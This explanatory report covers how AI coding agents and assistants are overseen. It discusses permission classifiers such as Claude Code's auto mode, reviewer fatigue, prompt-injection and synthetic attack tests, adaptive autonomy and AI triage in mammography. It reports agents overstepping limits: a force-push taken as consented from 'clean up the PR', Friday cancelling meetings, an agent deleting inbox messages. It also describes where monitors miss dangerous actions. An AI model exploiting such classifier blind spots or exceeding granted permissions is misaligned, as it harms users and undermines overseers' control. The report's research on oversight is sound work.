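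The same arithmetic applies to the classifier's strictness. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the quick screening alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second step cut the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. At an expected loss of $10 per action, the extra misses cost about $1.04, so the screening alone would be better if a false block cost less than about $13. If dangerous actions are a hundred times rarer, that threshold falls to 13 cents. The right strictness for someone building a hobby website is therefore probably wrong for a bank. Anthropic ships one setting for both and leaves the bank to add its own rules.

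### How far the figures can be trusted

Anthropic, which sells the product, chose the commands, paid for the study and published the result. The testers were not working on their own code, so a wrong approval could not hurt them. Developers with access to their employer's customer database may check more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The sample is large enough that chance matters little, but the 13.6% catch rate comes from paid testers in an artificial setting, and Anthropic did not run the same test on programmers who make a point of reading every prompt.

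Clearly dangerous commands are also the easiest for a classifier to catch when its instructions list such commands. In the earlier test, Anthropic used 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier accepted this as consent to a force-push. Nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%, so the two tests don't contradict each other. The 52 cases also include only those that somebody noticed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed a far larger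 share of unsafe actions than Anthropic had reported for ordinary use.

Commenting on the 17% figure, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully. Both statements can still be true after the August study, which mainly showed that few people seem to review so carefully.

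The August comparison also doesn't give a false-block rate for either reviewer, so a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-block rate comes from 10,000 actions by Anthropic's own employees, whose work may be unusual. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, include at least one block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But that figure doesn't separate dangerous actions from harmless ones blocked by mistake. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the classifier will block about nine of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones.

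Anthropic also has evidence from real use. In May and June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

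These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so comparing the two modes also requires knowing how often sessions in each are flagged. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Then there are about six harmful sessions in the first group and seven in the second, and auto mode is slightly worse. If the flagging rates are equal, auto mode is much better. Users also chose their own mode at that time, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work. Anthropic could settle most of this by randomly assigning users to the two modes.

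Outside firms did some of the testing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks against the classifier, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. On a second set that Anthropic never saw, the improved version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The gains on the second set are a good sign, because the fixes could have worked only on the attacks that Apollo had shared.

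Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping the agent will follow them. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4% if all 720 runs count as independent, but about 4% if only the 72 scenarios do. Real attackers also adapt to the defence they face. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster that year, wrote that he would love to be wrong but wanted more independent confirmation.

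OpenAI has also moved away from constant prompts. Its coding agent, Codex, has a permission mode called Auto-review. In the same test, 5.83% of the attacks against the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in this mode, compared with 19.03% in Codex's Full Access mode. Anthropic commissioned the comparison and acknowledges that the result could change with the new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released shortly before publication.

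### Errors that no permission prompt shows

A classifier of this kind looks for dangerous actions, not ordinary mistakes in the code. Auto mode also lets the agent edit project files without any review, so those mistakes reach the programmer unchecked. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more sets of code changes than others, which would give someone about 25% more to read.

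*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people do this reading. The study gave 36 participants six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code directly into the file. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks, which the participants knew covered only basic functions. In one of these, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds.

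Reviewers found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). After 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the solution was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. So a deployer can't identify weak reviews by asking reviewers how confident they are.

Participants made some check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 tasks, so a lack of extra checking explains few of the failures. Many of these checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent whether its code was right, could not have revealed the problem. To expose the refund error, participants had to think of testing a charge together with an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at it and didn't see what it meant.

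Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, but participants who were more skilled in Python, the programming language of the tasks, fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This links r and c in the cost rule, because a reviewer who catches more errors probably spends longer looking.

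Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people were more alert just after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came directly after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is a hint at most, but it fits the suspicion that people review a more reliable system less attentively. After participants saw their results from the first half of the session, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second half, perhaps because of the feedback or because of practice. An employer who plants test cases could easily tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

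These were short exercises with artificial defects, some much harder to find than others, and the share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Neither the 39% nor the testers' 13.6% is a general rate, and the two figures measure different jobs. The testers had to stop a dangerous command in the middle of other work, while these participants reviewed finished code with no time limit.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee agents at work. The developers set limits before the agent starts, plan the task with it, watch while it runs and review the result. Approving single commands is only a small part of this. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is the assumption the hidden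 defects exploited. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so habits elsewhere may differ.

The interviews and the figures on rejected plans together suggest that a person's attention is more useful at the start and end of a task than at each step in between. Automatic review of commands could free that attention, but neither Anthropic study shows whether developers then use it to review plans and finished code.

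### Who set the level

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a terminal session uses the mode named in the user's starting command. If the command doesn't name one, the session uses the mode set in any settings file, or Anthropic's default if there is none. The user, the employer and the vendor can therefore all influence which mode applies.

The user can switch modes at any time with a keystroke. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, who runs three or four sessions in auto mode at once but returns to manual review when the work touches other teams. His choice takes into account who would be harmed, which the classifier's catch rate does not measure. His colleagues also ban the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents, so stopping them does not depend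 on the classifier.

An employer can set the starting mode for its whole staff, remove auto mode, or forbid particular commands with rules that no employee can override. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. An employer can also have the classifier block something unless the user wants it, but this kind of rule is less secure because a developer can add a personal exception that defeats it.

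Anthropic chooses the default mode for Claude Code users who have not had one set. On 14 August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though they might see a one-time invitation to switch. Enterprise customers and API users at first had to opt in, which gave administrators time to review the change. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that from version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default. Anthropic can also temporarily disable auto mode remotely, and sessions then start with manual approval.

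Under the old default, users started by approving every action, and some gradually stopped over hundreds of sessions. New users now start without routine prompts. This is defensible because beginners are probably the worst reviewers, and asking them to approve shell commands they don't understand does not protect anyone. But beginners are also the least likely to tell the classifier which servers matter or to add their own checkpoints, so they depend most on Anthropic to set the level correctly.

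Anthropic had better evidence for its choice than any customer could have collected, since no single programmer can find out how 1,053 reviewers behave. Anthropic also benefits when agents run longer. The people whose records are in a customer's database had no part in the decision.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It had tested auto mode on Claude Code, so the catch rates apply to that product. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and version control lets them reverse many mistakes. Anthropic had pointed out in February that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. An agent that handles letters and invoices meets different cases from one that edits code, so its reviewer's catch rate, whether the reviewer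 is human or machine, needs to be measured on those cases.

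## Assistants that learn from their users when to ask

Claude Code's auto mode draws much the same line for every programmer between what the agent may do alone and what needs review. An assistant could instead learn from each user's answers to its requests where that user would draw the line. Researchers already had such assistants in daily use around 2000, and some of the problems they met remain.

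### Electric Elves

Electric Elves was a team of software assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member of the group had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, offer its user as a speaker and order lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that the group used the system for more than six months. Friday could track its user's location through a handheld computer with GPS, but it often had to guess his plans. Only the user knew whether he meant to turn up to a three o'clock meeting, and asking him about everything would have defeated the purpose of having an assistant.

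The first version of Friday learned from its user when to ask. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether they wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. A learning program used these answers to build two decision trees, which are branching series of questions that end in a choice. One tree chose what to do, and the other whether to do it without asking.

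Early tests looked promising, but the trees made no provision for a user who didn't reply. Friday would wait indefinitely for an answer while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time limit, so that after five minutes of silence Friday acted on its own. Several failures followed once the system ran day and night:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
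- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One Friday put off a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

The Friday that kept postponing the meeting was correctly applying a rule it had learned from its user's answers, but the colleagues who kept having to wait had no say in that rule. The decision trees also didn't factor in how much harm a mistake would do, so Friday treated a meeting with the director much like any other. And if the user didn't answer within the time limit, Friday made the decision itself, even though it had learned to leave that kind of decision to the user.

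The researchers replaced the trees with a planner that compares whole sequences of handovers. It takes into account how good the user's decision and Friday's are likely to be, how soon the user will probably answer, and how much the wait inconveniences everyone else. It can also allow more time for a decision, for example by moving the meeting back 15 minutes, but this is disruptive too.

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10, and the user has an even chance of answering within any five minutes. Delaying the meeting by 15 minutes subtracts 3, and waiting has no other penalty. Friday's own guess is worth 8 for a routine meeting but only 1 for an important one, because wrongly cancelling an important meeting does far more damage.

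| What Friday does | Routine meeting | Important meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Decides at once | 8 | 1 |
| Asks, and decides alone after five minutes | 9 | 5.5 |
| Asks, moves the meeting after five minutes, and decides alone only if there is still no answer 15 minutes later | 8.4 | 7.9 |

The old time limit used the middle sequence for every meeting. In this example, that sequence is best for the routine meeting but much worse than buying time for the important one. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where no single sequence did reasonably well in all situations. The planner also accounted for one long delay doing less harm than many short ones, and the penalties it used ruled out delaying the same meeting a fourth time.

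Over several months the planner made many thousands of decisions, which the researchers describe as consistently sensible, though they were judging their own system and some of them were its users. Friday's priorities now came largely from penalties the researchers had written in, because learning them from users' answers would have taken far more data than the group could supply. Users still wanted a direct say, so the researchers added constraints that let them forbid an action or reserve a certain decision for themselves.

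### Predicting what a user would approve

Friday's trees gave a yes or a no without measuring how much evidence supported it. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) proposes a method that tracks the amount of evidence. It uses a gateway, a program between an AI agent and its tools that allows each proposed action, blocks it, or asks the user.

The gateway models the user as having some tolerance, f, for each action in its context. The probability that the user approves is Φ(f), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a tolerance of 0 means a 50% chance of approval, 1 means 84% and 2 means 98%. The gateway can't observe f, so it estimates it from the user's answers with a Gaussian process. At the start it has no answers to use and asks about almost everything. Each approval raises the estimate for that action and each refusal lowers it, and the estimates for similar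 actions move in the same direction by less. If the user lets the agent write to one project folder, the estimate for the folder next to it also goes up. If the user refuses to let it delete a database table, the estimate for emptying a table goes down.

For each new action the gateway then has a best estimate μ and a variance σ², which is large when it has seen little that resembles the action. It predicts the chance of approval as roughly

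Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

If the predicted chance of approval is above an upper threshold, the gateway lets the action go ahead. If it is below a lower threshold, the gateway blocks the action, and if it is in between, the gateway asks the user. Suppose the upper threshold is 90% and two actions both have a best estimate of 2. One resembles many earlier cases, with σ at 0.5, so its predicted chance of approval is 96% and it goes ahead. The other is unfamiliar, with σ at 2, so its predicted chance is 81% and the gateway asks the user.

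People tend to become more permissive as they get used to an agent, and they may become cautious again when they start something new. The gateway therefore gives older answers less weight.

Whether the assistant asks depends on how likely the user is to approve. The size of the possible harm, H in the cost rule, affects the decision only to the extent that the user's answers reflect it. A deployer who wanted more protection would have to set a higher threshold for payments than for file edits, and couldn't derive that choice from the data.

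Ou tested the gateway on a simulated user with known tolerances, not on real users. The simulated user answered the gateway's requests over 1,500 decisions, and its trust suddenly dropped halfway through. After a learning phase, the gateway decided 68% of cases without asking, short of Ou's target of 85% to 90%, and 97.3% of those decisions were right. A simpler learner, which treated every tool separately, decided every case without asking and was right only 69% of the time. In this phase, the two had almost the same rates of wrongly allowed actions, 2.4% and 2.7%, although Ou presents the gateway as safer. Nearly all of the simpler learner's extra errors were acceptable actions that it blocked. The gateway's advantage was therefore mostly convenience, which still matters because people turn off a system that gets in their way.

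The simulated user also never got tired, and its answers followed the same formula that the gateway assumes, so the test couldn't show what happens when people approve requests without reading them. Ou points out that no public dataset tracks one person's approvals over a whole project.

The best evidence from real people is narrower, covering only which data they would let an agent use. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a user study on this question and trained a model to predict people's decisions. They measured accuracy only by whether the model matched what the person chose. It did so 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it was confident, which means about one confident prediction in 18 was wrong. With no earlier answers from a person, its accuracy was 66.9%, and one to four answers raised that by a further 10.8%.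 So people's permission decisions are fairly predictable from a small sample, partly because people often agree with one another.

### Learning from results

An assistant can also learn when to ask from what happens afterwards. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot that explores rough terrain and sometimes gets stuck. A remote operator can help by marking a point on the map for the robot to move towards. The usual approach is a fixed rule, such as calling the operator when the robot has moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds. The learned policy estimates how well the robot would do alone and how much the operator's help would add. It learned this from 134 simulated missions, by comparing how much new ground the robot covered with and without help.

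Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions each, while also checking photographs of objects that it had found.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

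The robot made fewer requests and achieved more when it used the learned policy. The operators' trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the sessions, so apparently they either didn't notice that its requests had improved or didn't care.

It was easy to measure how much new ground the robot covered, and the result of each request showed within seconds, so it didn't matter whether the operator habitually said yes. Mammogram researchers have a similar advantage because they can use old scans with known outcomes to train a system when to defer. An office assistant that emails a contract to the wrong person gets no such signal, or gets it weeks later.

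Long-term evidence is scarce in this field. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works on systems that adapt to the people they work with, and only 11 of those works observed people for more than a single episode. Habits such as reflexive approval take time to form, and most of these studies were too short to detect them. Nine of the works used a learned policy for when the system should step in, and six used a rule or threshold. Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover the range of methods, so these counts don't show which approach is more common in practice or which is better.

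### What an approval is worth as data

The first argument for learning from users is that they differ. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people approved or refused each action of a simulated assistant. Twelve let it read their recent bank transactions and 22 refused, so any single default would have been wrong for many of them. Fixed rules also fail in situations that the people who wrote them didn't foresee, as Friday's five-minute limit did. And collecting feedback takes no extra work, since a user who answers prompts produces labelled examples all day. The company Pheo wants to use such data commercially. Weber and Taneja (2026), who work there, propose in *The Digital Apprentice* that an agent should earn its autonomy skill by skill, as the person directing it has to correct it less often.

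However, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people may disagree with an agent less often because they have become more acquiescent, not because the agent has improved. Claude Code's users approved more than 90% of its prompts, and with a threshold of 90%, Ou's gateway would soon ask such a user about almost nothing. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% after 50 or more prompts. At that threshold, a gateway would keep asking about such commands if it had learned from fresh testers, but would let them through if it had learned from tired ones. Giving recent answers more weight makes this worse, because late in a session those answers come from tired people.

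The feedback is therefore less informative than its volume suggests. A careful reviewer might approve 99% of harmless commands and 10% of dangerous ones, so a single approval cuts the odds that a command is dangerous to about a tenth. If a tired reviewer approves 99% of harmless commands and 95% of dangerous ones, an approval lowers the odds by only 4%. Halving them takes 17 such approvals if each is an independent judgement, and more if the reviewer approves by reflex. A refusal from the same reviewer is far more informative, since it multiplies the odds of danger by five.

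One remedy is to weight each reviewer's answers according to how often that person approves dangerous actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends measuring this by planting known errors in an agent's output. Ten are enough to tell a reviewer who catches 90% of errors from one who catches 5%. An employer could do this easily, but people at home might not tolerate it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) suggests that the system draft new rules from the approval record and the attacks it missed, and that someone re-evaluate the rules before they take effect. Its test used 125 actions and AI models acting as reviewers, so it is unclear whether real approvals are good enough for this.

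A second problem is that a system stops learning about its user when it stops asking. In Ou's simulation, once the gateway was confident about a kind of action, it never asked about it again, so it couldn't detect a change in the user's tolerance. With the same number of questions, it also learned slightly less in every comparison by asking about uncertain cases than by asking about random ones. The obvious remedy is to keep checking a random share of the actions the system already allows.

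Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, work out where a limited number of checks does the most good. If w is the importance of a task, A is how much people's answers vary once the AI's prediction has been taken into account, and c is the cost of a check, each task should get checks in proportion to

√(w × A / c)

A task that matters 100 times as much as an otherwise identical one thus gets ten times as many checks. A is unknown at first, so the method estimates it from the checks as they come in. On a real survey with 68 questions, it matched the accuracy of evenly spread checks with up to 4.5% fewer checks. The reduction was much larger in constructed examples where tasks differed more in importance and cost. The method estimates averages, such as the typical answer to a survey question, so there is little reason to expect it to find a single disastrous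 payment.

Random checks are also poor at finding rare disasters. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, one in 1,000 does serious harm, and a person checks 2% at random. The 200 checks have only about an 18% chance of including a harmful action. If all 200 are clean, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 1.5%, which is 15 times the true rate. A system can also pool the answers of thousands of users and draw conclusions from similar actions, as Wu and colleagues' model and Ou's gateway do. This helps with common actions, but generalising from similar cases also led Tambe's Friday to cancel the meeting with the director. For rare actions that could do great harm, a fixed rule is probably safer than anything a system could learn from approvals.

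A new version of the model makes the old record less reliable, but some of it still applies. If a user never wants an assistant to post about her travels, that preference doesn't depend on the model, so an update doesn't change it. But if she let the agent merge code without review, that depended partly on how well the old version wrote code. Ou's gateway combines the user's preferences and the model's reliability into a single number. A deployer could track them separately, by learning preferences from users and measuring reliability with tests repeated for each version. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly suggests fully delegating tasks on which an agent has proved consistent and safe, and using human checkpoints where its behaviour is hard to predict.

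The hardest objection to answer is that acceptable risk is a value judgement, so data can't determine it. An approval does express the user's values, and learning from users may respect those values better than a vendor's default does. But when someone approves a payment, the system can't tell whether she judged the risk acceptable, didn't see it, or wanted to get back to work. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that helps with this problem. Anything the user does may change the system's estimate of what she wants, but only her verified consent changes what it is permitted to do, even when it is 96% sure she would say yes.

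Under that approach, the assistant uses what it learns to propose rules. If a user has approved ten messages to the same colleague, the assistant can propose a rule that allows messages to that colleague, and the user can accept, narrow or decline it. This adds another prompt, which she may also approve by reflex, but it concerns a general rule that she can look up and withdraw later, unlike a threshold inside a statistical model.

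### Rules written in advance

Users could also write their rules before the assistant starts, so it wouldn't need to learn from their approvals. Yan's experiment, run in August 2026, tested this approach with people who don't work in software. The 113 participants each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

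One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | AI model refers some | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
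| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time (seconds) | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. The difference from the group that approved each action was statistically reliable, but the difference from the group with the AI model was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time, because setting them took time. Yan added some people to this group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

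The rules did little because 114 of the 140 required the assistant to ask, which left the decision to the same person later in the day. These participants then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules. Yan can't say why this group approved more. Perhaps they assumed that anything still reaching them after they set rules had already passed some kind of check.

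"Never" would have been a better rule for private information, because the assistant didn't need any to do what the user had asked. Only ten of the 35 chose it, but people couldn't have known beforehand that the assistant wouldn't need the information. Someone who writes a rule in advance has to imagine the cases it will apply to, and people choose "ask" when they can't.

The AI model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, along with three necessary ones, but could not block anything itself. If it had blocked all ten, it would have stopped every unrequested action but also the three necessary ones. The participants let 46% of the unrequested actions through. But an unrequested action isn't necessarily harmful. In the group that was asked to approve every action, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which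 many people would call good service. So the 60% is not the catch rate used in the cost rule. Participants also had none of their own money or data at stake.

Written rules also need software to enforce them. Yan mentions an AI safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete messages from her real inbox. A program that checks each action against the rules is more secure than an instruction in the agent's prompt, but it has to recognise each action's category. Yan built one that used an AI model to categorise tools by their descriptions. When a category was set to "never", the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category.

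Written rules can still be useful. "Allow" and "never" worked as intended in the experiment because the categories were fixed in advance and the software followed them. It was hard to get people to commit to a rule, but the record of their answers could help, since it is easier to judge a proposed rule against ten real cases than to write one for cases that haven't happened yet.

### Whose preferences count

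Every method described so far learns from the user or asks the user for rules, so it leaves out everyone else. When Friday moved a meeting almost 50 times, its decisions affected the user's colleagues as much as the user. An assistant that perfectly matched a careless accountant's wishes would endanger the accountant's clients.

At work, the user often doesn't set the level of autonomy either. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a Stanford survey by Shao and colleagues, asked American workers which of their tasks they wanted AI agents to take over and how much involvement they wanted to keep. It also asked AI experts how much human involvement those tasks needed. The workers often wanted more than the experts thought necessary.

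The experts were judging what the technology can do, while the people who do a job usually know more about how it goes wrong and who suffers when it does. An employer who concludes that the workers are too cautious may therefore be wrong. Workers also have reasons for refusing automation that are unrelated to error rates, such as wanting to keep their job or the parts of it they enjoy. These reasons justify giving workers a say in how their work changes, but they are poor evidence of how reliable an agent is. A system that learned its limits from workers' refusals would mix these reasons with concerns about reliability.

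The workers' preferences are also not enough to decide what risks their customers should bear. A nurse may be glad to hand over the paperwork, but the patient has an interest in whether the dose is right. An assistant that learns its user wants to be asked more often can therefore usually start at once, because the extra questions mostly take up the user's own time. If it learns that the user wants to be asked less, and a mistake would harm somebody else, the change should wait until a person who would be accountable for that harm approves it.

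## Breast cancer screening: dividing mammograms between AI and radiologists

A breast cancer screening programme is a good place to learn from data what to leave to a machine, because it usually finds out whether its radiologists were right. An assistant that learns from approvals, by contrast, never finds out whether its user was right to approve. The programme takes X-ray images (mammograms) of thousands of apparently healthy women in much the same way, and decides whether to recall each woman for further tests. If it recalls her, the tests show whether she has cancer. If it doesn't, and a tumour is found before her next screening, doctors call it an interval cancer and can re-examine the old images.

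Not every interval cancer is a radiologist's error. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes that dense tissue can hide a tumour and that some cancers develop between screenings. But programmes use the interval cancer rate as a key measure of quality, because when screening misses more cancers, more appear later.

European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although only about six women in a thousand turn out to have cancer. Radiologists are scarce, so the programmes want to know which readings they could leave to AI.

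### Choosing which cases to hand over

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a program that classifies images should decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and t for passing the case to someone else. The program should pass the case on whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than t. If t is 0.3, it should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 70%.

Chow's rule puts the same price on every case that the program passes on, so it ignores whether the person who receives the case is any good at it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel addressed this in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), which introduced a method called learning to defer. The system learns from past cases where the person tends to be right as well as where the model does. If c is the cost of the person's time, it should defer when

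P(person is wrong) + c < P(model is wrong)

Suppose a radiologist has time for only one of the following three images. The error rates are invented.

| Image | AI wrong | Radiologist wrong | Change in expected errors if the radiologist decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint shadow in dense tissue | 40% | 45% | +0.05 |
| Scar from earlier surgery | 25% | 5% | −0.20 |
| Clear image, nothing unusual | 5% | 3% | −0.02 |

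The AI is least certain about the shadow, and under Chow's rule with t at 0.3, it would hand over only that image. But the radiologist finds the shadow even harder, so the expected number of errors across the three images rises from 0.70 to 0.75. Handing over the scar, which the radiologist recognises from the woman's records, reduces it to 0.50.

In real screening, missed cancers and unnecessary recalls also need different weights. An AI that called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time and miss every cancer. A designer therefore has to compare expected harm rather than accuracy alone, and someone has to decide how many unnecessary recalls are as bad as one missed cancer.

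In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) tested a way of training such a system on everyday photographs in 100 categories. Their simulated expert was right 94% of the time in some categories and guessed at random in the rest. For most of the experts they simulated, their system was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than one that deferred according to the model's confidence. They also found that the earlier training method of Madras and colleagues could produce a system that never deferred. The model eventually classified its training images almost perfectly, so deferring to the expert seemed to offer no benefit, even though the model still made mistakes on new images.

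In 2023, researchers at Google and elsewhere applied the idea to mammograms with a system called CoDoC. It learns from old cases which range of AI scores needs a clinician's opinion and which the AI can handle. On records from a British screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false positives (women recalled who turn out not to have cancer) than double reading, without missing a larger share of the cancers. It also cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

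This result was retrospective. The clinicians had read the images without CoDoC, so the result couldn't show how they would behave once the AI took most of the easy cases. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that, in retrospective studies, women whose images only the AI finds suspicious were never recalled, so nobody knows for certain whether the AI was right.

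### The Swedish trial

The best evidence from live screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Half the women had standard double reading. For the other half, a commercial AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10.

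The AI also marked suspicious spots on images that scored 8 or more. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were told to read the image before turning on the marks. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers after two years, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines their results with the earlier ones. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found.

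| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The additional cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

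A radiologist still read every image, so the trial did not test full autonomy. The AI decided which images got a second reader, and its scores and marks influenced the first. One would normally expect a single reader to find fewer cancers than two, so the scores and marks probably more than made up for the loss. But the trial changed all these things together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

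The radiologists also often overruled the AI. They had instructions to recall every woman whose AI score was in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these 655 women. Reviewers of coding agents, by contrast, let most of the dangerous commands through. Radiologists have years of training in deciding whom to recall, and agreeing with the AI to recall a woman means more work and a worried patient.

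The difference between 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it could easily be chance, although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial included more than 100,000 women, but the comparison rests on only 175 interval cancers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI support to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it narrowly met that standard.

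Follow-up also didn't reveal every cancer that standard reading had missed. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, but by the end doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. So without AI, most of the additional cancers probably would not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. If the standard group also had 420 cancers, double reading caught about 62% of them, not 73.8%.

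Screening can harm patients through overdiagnosis, which means finding and treating harmless cancers, and a higher detection rate can include more of these cases. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, so most of the extra detection may well be useful. Results from later screening rounds are needed to find out whether it is.

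### Images that no radiologist reads

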